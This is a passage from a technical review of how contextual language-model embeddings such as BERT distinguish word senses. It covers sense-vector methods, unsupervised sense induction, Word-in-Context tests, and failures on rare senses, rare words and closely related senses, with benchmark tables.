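which equals 1 when the shared words fill the top *n* places in the same order. The average in step 5 is

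**v**ₛ = Σ_w (1/rank(*w*)) **v**_w ÷ Σ_w 1/rank(*w*)

With only three typical words, their weights would be about 55%, 27% and 18%.

The vector for the device sense of "mouse" is therefore an average over words such as "device" and "pointer", and computing it requires no occurrence of "mouse". Restricted matching compares "mouse" only with its own senses, so its word form should affect all the candidates about equally. This may explain why the method works even though token vectors strongly reflect word form.

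The table compares SensEmBERT with other methods on the nouns of the standard collection.

| Method | Uses hand-labelled sentences | F1 on nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | No | 63.9 |
| Most frequent sense | Yes, to count senses | 67.6 |
| BERT-large, averages from SemCor | Yes | 69.3 |
| The same, with a most-frequent-sense fallback | Yes | 75.5 |
| SensEmBERT, Wikipedia text only | No | 74.5 |
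| SensEmBERT, Wikipedia text and definitions | No | 75.9 |
| LMMS | Yes | 78.0 |
| SensEmBERT with SemCor added | Yes | 80.4 |

SensEmBERT did slightly better than SemCor averages with a fallback, and about two points worse than LMMS. Adding hand-labelled sentences raised SensEmBERT's score by 4.5 points, but on the 812 nouns whose correct sense never occurs in SemCor, it lowered the score from 76.9 to 70.4.

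SensEmBERT also works in languages with almost no hand-labelled text. Using a multilingual version of BERT, it scored between 64.1 and 78.0 on Italian, Spanish, French and German test sets, an average of 2.5 points above the best earlier systems.

SensEmBERT covers only nouns because NASARI does. Wikipedia has an article on the computer mouse but no separate article for each sense of "keep", so it isn't obvious where similar text for verbs would come from. SensEmBERT also depends on a good deal of human work. Wikipedia's editors wrote each article about one concept, and BabelNet records which concept that is, so each article serves as a labelled document even though nobody labelled its sentences.

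Synonyms are another possible substitute for labels. *Context-Aware Semantic Similarity Measurement for Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation* (Martinez-Gil, 2023) replaced the ambiguous word with a synonym for each sense and chose the sense whose synonym changed the sentence's vector least. On the 20 nouns of CoarseWSD-20, the best of six BERT-type sentence encoders was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.4% for always choosing the most frequent sense. Three of the six fell below that baseline, one of them at 54.4%. Because the encoder was chosen on the test data, 77.7% is probably too high. The method compares sentence vectors, so its results are only indirect evidence about token vectors.

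### Grouping occurrences without a dictionary

Word sense induction uses no sense inventory. A program sorts many sentences containing the same word into groups, ideally one for each sense. The direct approach is to cluster the token vectors. Agglomerative clustering, for example, starts with every occurrence in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until a stopping rule applies.

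Another approach clusters the words that a model predicts as replacements. *Word Sense Induction with Neural biLM and Symmetric Patterns* (2018) did this with a recurrent network, and Amrami and Goldberg switched to BERT in *Towards better substitution-based word sense induction* (2019). BERT's predictions sometimes fit the sentence but not the word, and "eyes" is a likely prediction for "dogs" in "my dogs are brown". Amrami and Goldberg therefore also had BERT fill the gap in sentences like "my dogs (or even ___) are brown", and averaged the scores from the two predictions. *Multilingual Substitution-based Word Sense Induction* (2024) found that "or even" and "and also" worked slightly better than plain "or" and "and".

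For each occurrence, Amrami and Goldberg drew 15 random samples of 20 words from the likely replacements. They reduced the weight of uninformative words and clustered all the samples into up to ten groups. An occurrence with 12 of its 15 samples in one group belongs 80% to that group. They then merged each group that was the best fit for fewer than two occurrences into its nearest neighbour.

The replacements make the groups easy to interpret. One group for the verb "meet" had "convene", "group" and "crowd" among its most typical words, which suggests meetings of many people. WordNet does not make this distinction.

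Eyal and colleagues adapted the method to all of English Wikipedia. Storing a BERT-large vector for every relevant token would have taken over 8 terabytes, but the five likeliest replacements for each token fitted into 20 gigabytes. For each word, they drew a graph whose nodes are the replacements, and linked two replacements whenever BERT predicted both for the same occurrence. An algorithm then divided the graph into communities, aiming for the highest modularity:

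*Q* = (1/2*m*) Σ [*W*(*u*,*v*) − *k*ᵤ*k*ᵥ/(2*m*)], over pairs *u*, *v* in the same community

Here *W*(*u*,*v*) is the number of occurrences that link *u* and *v*, *k*ᵤ is the total weight of the links at *u*, and *m* is the total weight of all links. The subtracted term is the weight expected by chance, so *Q* is high when links fall mostly inside communities. "Bass" produced five communities, including one with "guitar" and "drum", one with "perch" and "shark", and one with "tenor" and "baritone". The graph determines the number of senses, which averaged 3.13 over 16,081 words.

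#### Scoring groups against a dictionary

Induced groups have no names, so researchers compare them with dictionary labels by checking which occurrences are grouped together. In the B-cubed measure, an occurrence's precision is the share of its group that has the same sense, and its recall is the share of that sense's occurrences that are in its group. B-cubed F combines the averages of the two. Paired F also combines precision and recall, but computes them over pairs of occurrences.

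V-measure is based on entropy *H*, a measure of uncertainty. It is the harmonic mean of

homogeneity = 1 − *H*(sense | group) / *H*(sense)

completeness = 1 − *H*(group | sense) / *H*(group)

Homogeneity is high when each group contains one sense, and completeness is high when each sense stays in one group.

Suppose a word occurs ten times, eight times in sense A and twice in sense B. These would be the scores for five ways of grouping the occurrences:

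| Grouping | B-cubed F | Paired F | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A together, all B together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything in one group | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Every occurrence in its own group | 0.33 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Six A together, the other two A with both B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Four A, four A, two B | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Putting every occurrence in a single group separates no senses, yet it scores higher than both imperfect groupings on B-cubed F and paired F. Most occurrences have sense A, so these measures reward keeping them together more than isolating the two exceptions. V-measure has the opposite weakness, as it scores giving every occurrence its own group almost as high as the fourth grouping, because each group contains only one sense.

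Real test sets show the same effects. On the data from a 2010 competition, putting all of a word's occurrences in one group scores 63.5 on paired F, and putting each occurrence in its own group scores 31.7 on V-measure. AutoSense, a leading system before BERT, scored 61.7 and 9.8, below the trivial answer's score on each measure. Researchers usually report the geometric mean of the two measures, which is zero for both trivial answers. A 2013 competition allowed an occurrence to have several senses, and its score combines adapted versions of B-cubed F and normalised mutual information, another entropy-based measure.

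| System | 2010 data | 2013 data |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSense | 24.6 | 22.2 |
| Amrami and Goldberg, BERT | 53.6 | 37.0 |
| Eyal and colleagues | 53.8 | 34.7 |
| PolyLM, base version | 51.6 | 38.6 |

*PolyLM* (Ansell, Bravo-Marquez and Pfahringer, 2021) trains a new language model instead of reading senses from a frozen one. The model has eight vectors for each common word and is trained so that the probability of a word is the sum of the probabilities of its senses.

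The combined scores are a weak measure of whether a system finds the right number of senses. When Amrami and Goldberg supplied the true number for each word, their score on the 2013 data rose by only about half a point. They also checked the groups by hand and found that most errors came from splitting one sense, merging several, or relying too much on the topic of the sentence.

Eyal and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with human judges. Two annotators, who had earlier sorted the uses of the 20 nouns in CoarseWSD-20 without a dictionary, also named each induced group after seeing its typical words and a few examples. The named groups gave the right sense with an F1 of 87.5, compared with 49.7 for always choosing the most frequent sense. However, the annotators could give two groups the same name, so splitting a sense did not lower the score. The nouns were also already known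 to be ambiguous, with clearly different meanings.

#### Induction on ordinary text

The competition data contain mostly ambiguous words, so a system rarely has to discover that a word has only one sense. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2025) uses a test meant to be closer to real text. It draws nouns, verbs and adjectives at random from the SemCor words that occur at least twice, and keeps all their occurrences. The development set has 15,308 occurrences of 1,271 words, with an average of 1.94 senses per word. The test set is about the same size and contains different words.

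They chose B-cubed F as their main measure and gave frequent words more weight. Of the measures they compared, it was the only one that penalised all four kinds of error they considered. These are the scores on the development set:

| Method | All | Verbs | Adjectives | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group per word | 73.6 | 65.7 | 80.0 | 75.2 |
| One group per occurrence | 24.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 | 24.1 |
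| PolyLM, large version | 73.0 | 68.5 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| BERT-large, replacements | 71.0 | 65.2 | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| BERT-large, vectors, agglomerative | 71.1 | 65.8 | 75.7 | 72.3 |
| BERT-large, vectors, X-means | 70.2 | 63.2 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 66.9 | 63.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 64.2 | 68.7 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 59.7 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

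Overall, no method beat putting all of a word's uses in one group, though several did for verbs, which have the most senses. Mosolova and colleagues suspect that researchers designed systems that split words into senses too readily because the older test sets contained many ambiguous words.

The agglomerative clustering method chose the number of groups by the silhouette coefficient, which requires at least two. It therefore divided every word with three or more occurrences, even if all of them had the same sense. X-means can return a single group but still fell short of the baseline, so the silhouette rule explains only part of the problem.

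Adding up to 150 unlabelled sentences per word from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, raised the agglomerative method's score from 71.1 to 73.6, level with the baseline. Mosolova and colleagues argue that the extra sentences fill gaps between occurrences and create new links. They may also reduce the silhouette problem, since the second group can consist entirely of Wikibooks sentences, leaving the SemCor occurrences together. On the test set, this version scored 74.0, compared with 74.4 for one group per word and 72.7 for PolyLM.

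Even the 74.0 result relied on some labels, because Mosolova and colleagues used the labelled development set to choose BERT's layer and the number of added sentences.

Only methods that used Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, beat the baseline overall. The best one fine-tuned BERT on Wiktionary's example sentences, forced examples of the same sense into the same group, and took the number of groups from the dictionary. It scored 75.7 on the development set and 76.0 on the test set. Choosing the number of groups by silhouette coefficient instead gave a development score of 73.8. Much of the difficulty thus seems to come from not knowing how many senses a word has, which is a separate problem from telling them apart.

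The ranking also depends on the measure. On normalised mutual information, PolyLM scored 33.6 and BERT's replacements 32.1, both above the 28.1 for one group per word. Mosolova and colleagues trust this measure less because it rises when a system splits one sense into several pure groups. Their test also treats WordNet as correct, so a system loses points for reasonable distinctions that WordNet doesn't make, such as separating large meetings from small ones.

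Liétard and others (2024) obtained a higher B-cubed score, about 80, but it may not be comparable. According to the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, they clustered each word's BERT vectors and then grouped the clusters of different words into shared concepts. Mosolova and colleagues note that the score gives rare and frequent words equal weight and covers only nouns that occur more than ten times.

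The prompted models had to sort all of a word's sentences in one answer. The Llama models tended to lose track after about 300 sentences, and all three prompted models sometimes added explanations, asked for a list of senses or refused. The models date from 2024, and the prompt didn't allow them to list the senses before sorting. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of what newer models could do, and they come from written answers, not token vectors.

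### Do two uses share a sense?

In the Word-in-Context task, a system judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so it doesn't have to name or count senses. The dataset treats "carry" as having different meanings in carrying camping gear and sound carrying over water, but "cup" as having the same meaning for the metal cup in a jock strap and the wax cups that bees fill with honey, though not every reader would agree. Half the pairs share a sense, so guessing scores 50%.

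Loureiro and colleagues matched the word in each of two sentences to its nearest sense vector and answered "same" if both matches were the same sense. With ALBERT-xxlarge, LMMS-SP was right 67.9% of the time, and the other three models scored between 66.1% and 67.8%. The method can be right by accident, since two wrong matches to the same sense also give "same". Loureiro and colleagues call it unsupervised because it uses no training pairs from the task, though the sense vectors depend on SemCor's labels and the layer weights come from a second labelled corpus.

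A simpler method, which needs no sense vectors, computes the cosine between the two token vectors and labels the pair "same" if it exceeds a threshold. Liu, Liu and colleagues averaged the top four layers of frozen BERT and got 68.5%, about the same as LMMS-SP. Hundreds of thousands of sense labels apparently give little advantage when the task is only to decide whether two uses match. The threshold is set using labelled pairs, but a single number can't store much information about particular words. Because the test is balanced, the median cosine might serve as a threshold without any labels, although that would exploit how the test was built.

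Liu, Liu and colleagues then tried to make the vectors more sensitive to context without using sense labels. Their method, MirrorWiC, takes 10,000 raw Wikipedia sentences, picks a random word in each and makes a second copy of the sentence. For BERT, it hides a stretch of text on each side of the word in one copy, and it randomly switches off parts of the network for both. Training then brings the word's two vectors, **x** and **x**′, closer together and pushes them away from the vectors **y** of words in other sentences. The loss for each pair is

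−log [exp(cos(**x**, **x**′)/0.04) / Σ exp(cos(**x**, **y**)/0.04)]

which falls as the copies become more similar to each other and less similar to everything else. Sometimes another sentence contains the same word in the same sense, and training pushes those vectors apart too. Liu, Liu and colleagues accept this, partly because they think every context changes a word's meaning slightly.

| Method | Accuracy | Model weights changed | Labels used |
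|---|---|---|---|
| LMMS-SP, ALBERT-xxlarge | 67.9% | No | Sense labels for vectors and layer weights |
| Cosine threshold, BERT | 68.5% | No | Labelled pairs for the threshold |
| Cosine threshold, BERT with MirrorWiC | 71.9% | Yes | Labelled pairs for the threshold and training settings |
| Fine-tuned BERT-large | 69.6% | Yes | The task's training pairs |
| Fine-tuned T5, 11 billion parameters | 76.9% | Yes | The task's training pairs |

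MirrorWiC gained 3.4 points and scored higher than fine-tuned BERT-large, though the fine-tuned models were tested on a slightly different version of the benchmark. Because MirrorWiC changes the model's weights, its score doesn't measure the original pretrained vectors. But 10,000 unlabelled sentences are unlikely to have taught BERT much that was new, so the result suggests that BERT had already learned more about word meaning than the cosine between its original vectors shows.

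The score depends heavily on which vectors the threshold is applied to. Eyal and colleagues trained one fixed vector for each of their induced senses and scored only 58.3%, also with a threshold tuned on labelled pairs. ELMo scored 57.7%.

Human similarity ratings allow a test that needs no threshold. In the Usim dataset, people rated how similar a word's meaning was in two sentences. The cosines between frozen BERT's token vectors had a rank correlation of 0.55 with these ratings, which rose to 0.62 after MirrorWiC. The frozen model's result involved no fitting to labels, since the ratings were used only to score it.

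## Why does the read-out fail for rare senses and rare words?

Many failures occur because most read-outs need labelled sentences, and most rare senses have none. The model may also represent a sense poorly because that use was rare in its pretraining data, and its tokenizer splits many rare words into fragments that have little to do with their meaning. Cosine similarity can also mislead, because it varies with how common a word is.

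### Senses without labelled examples

SemCor's labels cover only 16.1% of WordNet's roughly 207,000 senses, so LMMS has to infer most of its stored vectors. Loureiro and Camacho-Collados report higher coverage for the senses of ambiguous words (26.2%) than for words with only one sense (7.4%). These percentages imply that about 71,000 of the roughly 96,000 senses of ambiguous words have no labelled example.

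A sense vector inferred from related words is also at a disadvantage when another sense of the same word has labelled examples. The vector built from those examples contains traces of the word itself, while the inferred vector contains few or none. Token vectors strongly reflect word form, so a new occurrence will probably lie closer to the labelled sense whatever the sentence is about. This would explain why adding SemCor's examples to SensEmBERT made it worse on nouns whose correct sense SemCor lacks.

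These failures have little effect on the usual scores, because most words in running text are used in a common sense, which SemCor usually covers. *FEWS* (Blevins, Joshi and Zettlemoyer, 2021) tests rare senses on a larger scale, using example sentences from Wiktionary, mostly quotations from published text. Its test set has one sentence for each of 10,000 senses. Half of these senses are absent from the training sentences, and the rest occur there about twice each. The standard collection of test sets contains only 796 senses that SemCor lacks.

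| System | What it learns from the FEWS training sentences | Accuracy, senses with training examples | Accuracy, senses without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | Counts of senses | 51.5 | 0.0 |
| Fixed word vectors, sentence against definition | Nothing | 44.1 | 39.0 |
| Linear probe on frozen BERT | Weights for the probe | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| BEM, trained on SemCor only | Nothing | 57.9 | 56.8 |
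| BEM, trained on FEWS | New weights for BERT | 79.1 | 66.5 |
| People, on 300 development sentences | Nothing | 80.4 | 79.9 |

The probe has separate weights for each sense, so it cannot learn to recognise a sense that never occurs in training. Matching against averages would also fail for these senses, because there would be no examples to average. The score of zero is therefore due to missing labels and isn't evidence that BERT's vectors fail to distinguish the senses. BEM avoids this problem by retraining BERT to match words with definitions, which exist for every sense.

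When labels exist, the frozen vectors work fairly well. With about two examples per sense, the probe scored only 7 points below BEM, even though it used BERT's final layer. But a sense with few sentences in Wiktionary isn't necessarily rare elsewhere. FEWS includes the social media sense of the verb "like", which is now very common. FEWS therefore mainly tests the effect of scarce labels, and it is less informative about senses that were rare in the model's training text.

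Trained systems have since improved on BEM. In *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026) fine-tuned language models with up to 4 billion parameters to reason about the neighbouring words before choosing a sense. Their two best models beat the previous best systems on FEWS and generalised well to unseen senses. The models were trained on about 100,000 FEWS sentences, so these results are not evidence about frozen vectors.

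### Retrieving rare senses by example

A model can group the uses of a rare sense together even if nobody has stored a vector for that sense. Gessler and Schneider (2021), in *BERT Has Uncommon Sense*, tested this by taking a word in one sentence, ranking all other occurrences of the same lemma by cosine similarity, and counting how many of the top 50 had the same sense. They used the sense labels only to score the ranking.

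Gessler and Schneider used two collections. OntoNotes covers nouns and verbs, using WordNet senses merged until annotators agreed well enough. It supplied 50,395 queries against 229,989 stored occurrences. A dictionary project on English prepositions supplied 8,020 queries against 33,090. They dropped senses with fewer than five stored examples. They called a sense rare if it accounted for less than a quarter of its lemma's stored occurrences, so a rare sense of a very common word could still have many examples.

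The score for one query is the average precision over the top 50 results:

(1/50) Σₖ *P*(*k*), for *k* from 1 to 50

where *P*(*k*) is the share of the first *k* results that have the right sense. In one query, "pull" occurs in a sentence about the pressure to "pull off another million before lunch". Only 5 of the 78 stored occurrences of "pull" have this sense, and BERT ranked them 3rd, 4th, 5th, 6th and 41st. That works out at about 21%. Even a perfect ranking would score only 32%, because after the fifth result there is nothing left to find. The researchers therefore report the scores of a random and a perfect ranking alongside the models'.

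These are the average scores, in per cent, for lemmas with fewer than 500 stored occurrences. The two models whose names begin with "Distil" are smaller versions trained to imitate the originals.

| Model | Nouns and verbs, rare senses | Nouns and verbs, other senses | Prepositions, rare senses | Prepositions, other senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 11.6 | 62.4 | 11.6 | 56.3 |
| BERT | 41.6 | 81.9 | 59.6 | 83.5 |
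| DistilBERT | 39.8 | 81.3 | 58.1 | 83.2 |
| ALBERT | 40.4 | 81.8 | 56.5 | 82.2 |
| RoBERTa | 32.9 | 78.4 | 39.8 | 76.8 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 29.3 | 76.5 | 32.4 | 72.2 |
| XLNet | 28.7 | 75.1 | 35.8 | 74.1 |
| GPT-2 | 18.3 | 69.6 | 21.8 | 63.4 |
| Perfect ranking | 82.0 | 93.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 |

Every model beat the random ranking for rare senses and for more frequent lemmas. The raw scores exaggerate the difference between rare and common senses, because a random ranking already does well when most occurrences share one sense. For nouns and verbs, BERT covers 43% of the distance from random to perfect for rare senses and 62% for other senses. For prepositions, the figures are 57% and 62%. Rare senses are harder to retrieve, but BERT's vectors still group many of their uses together.

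Some successes depend on grammar or wording more than meaning. For "on" in a sentence about being on about 20 pills a day, BERT ranked 6 of the 14 matching uses in the top 50 of 1,728 occurrences. The top three results all contained "I was on", as the query did. The eight it missed included "high on drugs" and "drunk on Scotch", which are close in meaning but differ in structure.

#### Large differences between similar models

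The models differ much more on rare senses than on common ones. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and trained on about ten times as much text, which should include more examples of most rare senses. Yet it retrieved those senses less well than BERT, which suggests that lack of exposure in pretraining isn't the whole explanation. RoBERTa also beats BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, so general test performance is a poor guide to how well a model retrieves rare senses.

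Part of the gap may come from the choice of layer. Gessler and Schneider used the final layer of every model, and in the tests by Teglia and colleagues described above, using the final layer reduced RoBERTa's performance more than BERT's. Dominant dimensions could also have distorted XLNet's cosines.

In GPT-2, a word's vector can't reflect the words after it, such as the "off" in "pull off" or the name of a drug after "on". The vector therefore lacks much of the evidence for these senses, regardless of what the model learned in pretraining.

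Gessler and Schneider also fine-tuned each model on between 100 and 2,500 words labelled with broad categories of meaning. They used few words so that fine-tuning would make information already in the models easier to read out without adding much. For rare senses of nouns and verbs with over 500 occurrences, RoBERTa rose from 45.2 to 53.7 and XLNet from 36.2 to 51.4, and both overtook BERT, which went from 48.5 to 49.8. RoBERTa remained behind BERT for less frequent lemmas, and GPT-2 didn't improve in either group. RoBERTa and XLNet probably already contained much of the information about rare senses, in a form that final-layer cosines don't capture well. The fine-tuned scores are the best from several runs, so they may be slightly too high.

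### A preference for common senses

Some systems favor common senses even when those senses are not much more frequent in the training data. Blevins and colleagues trained BEM only on FEWS, where common and rare senses have similar numbers of examples, and then tested it on the standard collection.

| Training data for BEM | F1, each word's most frequent sense | F1, other senses |
|---|---|---|
| SemCor | 94.1 | 52.6 |
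| FEWS | 72.6 | 55.5 |

With FEWS, a gap of 17.1 points remained. Blevins and colleagues think BERT probably acquired its preference for common senses in pretraining, since ordinary text contains far more examples of them. That is plausible, but FEWS is also less balanced than it looks. Always choosing the sense with the most FEWS training examples was right for about half of the test senses that occur in training, even though their words had 4.7 candidate senses on average. Less common senses may also be harder to tell apart for reasons unrelated to frequency.

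Large language models provide further evidence, because they can choose or translate a sense without any stored sense vectors. Navigli reports that they tend to default to common meanings. In a translation test of ambiguous words, GPT-4 translated about 70% of them suitably, and about 60% in some languages. GPT-4o scored 77 on 42D, which covers 42 subject areas, compared with 82.3 on the corrected standard collection. It scored 45.6 on HARDEN, the set of especially hard items from Maru and others, but that result is harder to interpret because the items are difficult for many reasons. All these scores come from prompted models' answers or translations.

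#### Whether averaging reduces the bias

Averaging avoids one source of this preference because it does not take into account how often each sense occurs in the labelled data. Loureiro and colleagues gave this explanation for why averaging did better than fine-tuning at identifying the less common senses in CoarseWSD-20.

That test contains nouns with clearly different meanings and enough examples, so the finding is convincing for such nouns but is weaker evidence about rare WordNet senses. Averaging can't undo a bias the model acquired in pretraining, and it doesn't help with a sense that has no examples.

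A model can also become less biased towards common senses without getting much better at recognising rare ones. When BEM was trained on FEWS instead of SemCor, the gap between its scores on common and other senses shrank by more than half, but mostly because its score on common senses fell. Its score on other senses rose by only 2.9 points. The two datasets use different dictionaries, which probably lowered both scores, so the true benefit for rare senses may be somewhat larger.

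### Rare words and fragments

Rare words cause a different problem, because BERT splits any word outside its fixed vocabulary into pieces that may be misleading. *Rare Words* (Schick and Schütze, 2019) gives the example of "unicycle", which BERT splits into "un", "ic", "y" and "cle", breaking up both "uni" and "cycle". For the prompt "A unicycle is a", BERT's top predictions were "structure", "unit" and "chain". For "kumquat" they were "noun", "horse" and "dog", while for the common word "lime" they included "lemon" and "fruit".

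Schick and Schütze built a test from such sentences and took the correct answers from WordNet. They grouped the words by their frequency in a Wikipedia corpus of just under a billion words. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The table shows results for the 12-layer BERT.

| What the model has to supply | Under 10 occurrences | 10 to 99 | 100 or more |
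|---|---|---|---|
| A more general term, such as "fruit" for "lingonberry" | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 |
| A term of the same kind, such as "pizza" for "samosa" | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.294 |

When predicting terms of the same kind as a given word, BERT had a correct answer among its first 16 predictions for more than half of the words with over 256 occurrences. For rarer words, the highest-ranked correct answer most often came between 64th and 128th.

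Bad splits can't explain all of this. "Salsify", a root vegetable, has no smaller meaningful parts, so no way of splitting the word would reveal what it means. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) found that splitting often makes a word's vector worse, though not for every kind of word, and that more pieces don't necessarily mean lower quality. Averaging the pieces' vectors, the usual practice in read-outs, was nearly always the best of the methods it compared.

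The effect on disambiguation depends on the kind of matching. Many rare words have only one sense in WordNet, so restricted matching gets them right however poor their vectors are. Unrestricted matching searches the whole inventory and can still get them wrong. The splitting study also found that cosines tend to be higher between two split words than in pairs with an unsplit word, so unrestricted matching may favour some entries for reasons unrelated to meaning. A poorly represented rare word could also be a weak cue for the senses of neighbouring words.

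To remedy this, Schick and Schütze propose attentive mimicking, which trains a small network to produce a word's input vector from its spelling and from sentences that contain it. For words with under 10 occurrences, it raised the word-prediction score from 0.276 to 0.300 for general terms and from 0.147 to 0.213 for terms of the same kind. The score rose much more for misspellings, from 0.020 to 0.254. The method made results worse for frequent words, so they suggest replacing only the vectors of rare words. They tested only word prediction, so it is unclear how much the new vectors would improve disambiguation.

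#### Replacing the word with an invented one

An invented word is the extreme case of a rare word. In the test by Yae and others described earlier, GPT-4's score fell by about 14 points when an invented word replaced the ambiguous one. This suggests that GPT-4 gets much of the meaning from context but also relies on what it learned about the word in training.

A model has no knowledge of an invented word and will normally also split it into fragments, so the test combines two difficulties. It also measures written answers, which are only indirect evidence about token vectors. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* notes that the study used few test items.

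### Cosine similarity and word frequency

The vectors of common words are more spread out than those of rare words, which affects cosine similarity. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied 5,423 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context data, using the average of BERT's last four layers. More frequent words had lower cosines, whether or not the word had the same meaning in both sentences. The effect remained after they controlled for the word's number of senses, its part of speech and whether its form was the same in both sentences.

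A pair counted as "same" if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training pairs. In the tenth of the data with the most frequent words, this rule labelled 25% of pairs "same", whereas people had labelled 54% "same". A single threshold for all words is therefore too strict for common ones.

To see why, Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and calculated the radius of the smallest ball that contains all ten vectors. The radius correlated with the logarithm of the word's frequency at 0.62. In two dimensions, a ball of radius *r* whose centre is at distance *d* from the origin extends over an angle of

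2 arcsin(*r*/*d*)

If *d* is 10, a ball of radius 3 spans about 35 degrees, so no two uses of the word can have a cosine below 0.82. A ball of radius 5 spans 60 degrees, and the cosine can be as low as 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 would accept every pair of uses for the word with the smaller ball but might reject many for the word with the larger one, even pairs with the same sense. How many it rejects depends on where the vectors lie inside the ball, which the radius and *d* don't determine.

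A simple correction, adding word frequency to cosine, raised the explained variation in human similarity ratings only from 44.3% to 44.6% in a second dataset. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later method that shortens each vector according to the word's frequency before calculating the cosine, and reports that it resolves the underestimation.

This distortion probably does little harm in restricted matching, where all the candidates are senses of one word. If the word's frequency lowers all their cosines by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same. The distortion matters more for thresholds, as in the Word-in-Context task, and for unrestricted matching, which compares vectors built from words of very different frequencies. It may also affect inferred vectors, which come from other words. Zhou and colleagues measured the frequency of words, so their results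 don't show whether common and rare senses of a single word differ in the same way.

### Changing the stored vectors but not the model

If better stored vectors correct an error without any change to the model, the model's token vector already contained enough information. The automatic labels for one-sense words described earlier can be used to test this. Loureiro and Camacho-Collados compared them with two other automatically labelled corpora, OMSTI and T-o-M, each combined with SemCor. The scores are for LMMS with BERT-large, without definitions.

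| Labels | Coverage, ambiguous words (%) | Coverage, one-sense words (%) | Coverage, all senses (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemCor alone | 26.2 | 7.4 | 16.1 | 74.0 |
| With OMSTI | 26.8 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 71.9 |
| With T-o-M | 28.5 | 7.5 | 17.2 | 67.9 |
| With one-sense words | 26.2 | 82.9 | 56.7 | 74.5 |

Coverage rose from 16.1% to 56.7%, but no sense of an ambiguous word gained its first example. The new labels help only indirectly, through WordNet's links, which may be why the score rose by just half a point. T-o-M did add examples for ambiguous words, yet the score fell by 6.1 points. Wrong labels are a likely reason, since words with several senses are much harder to label automatically than words with one.

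ARES gathers more contexts for the ambiguous senses themselves. In *With More Contexts Comes Better Performance*, Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli (2020) built its sense vectors from both hand-labelled and automatically labelled sentences. Choosing the nearest sense vector scored 77.9 F1 on the standard collection, compared with 75.4 for LMMS. According to Loureiro and colleagues, ARES combines layers and represents definitions in the same way as LMMS, so the 2.5-point difference comes mainly from the added contexts. ARES also scored slightly higher than GlossBERT, which retrains BERT and reached 77.0. Some of LMMS's errors therefore came from its stored sense vectors, not from BERT's token vectors.

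More labels can't correct every error. If GPT-2 computes the vector for "pull" before it processes "off", no stored vector can supply the missing cue. The same applies when BERT splits an unfamiliar word into fragments and the sentence contains few other clues. These failures come from the model, and correcting them requires a different input or a different model.

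## Why does the read-out fail for words with many related senses?

The read-out also makes errors on common words with plenty of labelled examples, especially verbs. The token vectors for related senses lie close together, so ordinary differences between sentences can put an occurrence closer to the average for the wrong sense. Some of these errors involve differences in meaning that readers notice but cosine similarity doesn't capture, while others involve WordNet senses that readers also struggle to tell apart.

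### More senses and closer senses

Suppose a word has two equally common senses whose occurrences scatter around their averages in a bell curve. Let *d* be the distance between the averages and σ the standard deviation along the line joining them. Matching goes wrong when an occurrence falls beyond the midpoint, which happens with probability

error = Φ(−*d* / 2σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. If the averages are 4σ apart, about 2% of matches are wrong. At 2σ the figure is 16%, and at 1σ it is 31%. A third sense far from both makes little difference. But if three senses lie in a row, 2σ apart, the middle one has a close neighbour on each side and its error rate is 32%.

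Results from real vectors also suggest that closeness matters more than number. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, trained a linear probe on BERT's vectors for each of 401 SemCor words, using only senses with at least ten occurrences. They also calculated each word's sense entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ₛ log *p*ₛ

where *p*ₛ is the share of the word's occurrences that have sense *s*. Entropy rises when a word has more senses or uses them more evenly. The probes did worse on words with higher entropy, but entropy explained only 6% of the variation in F1 between words. In a smaller sample, the average F1 was 0.992 for pairs of unrelated senses and 0.752 for pairs of related ones. Nair and colleagues decided for themselves which pairs were related, but the gap is large.

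Verbs tend to have many closely related senses. Loureiro and colleagues count 41 WordNet senses for "run", twelve of which denote some kind of motion.

### Near misses

In many of the errors that Wiedemann and colleagues found in BERT's matches, the predicted sense was close to the correct one. In one sentence, people drink coffee while "watching the balloons inflate", and the correct label is the sense of looking attentively. The closest labelled sentence describes a captain returning to his post to watch a scouting plane, and its label is the sense of following with the eyes or the mind. Watching balloons inflate seems to involve both.

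"Bank" produced similar errors. A sentence about not yet paying a cheque "into the bank" has the label for a financial institution. Its closest match, a sentence about money deposited "in his bank", has the label for a bank building. Either label would suit either sentence. Wiedemann and colleagues say that the two senses in the "grass bank" error described earlier might also be interchangeable in that context.

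Such errors may occur either because the vectors don't encode a distinction that readers make, or because the dictionary separates senses that people don't distinguish in practice. If people independently label the same sentences with the same senses, the distinction is probably real.

### How well people agree on WordNet senses

Loureiro and colleagues note that annotators agreed on 64% to 80% of the labels in three of the five competitions in the standard collection, and that systems based on BERT score in about the same range.

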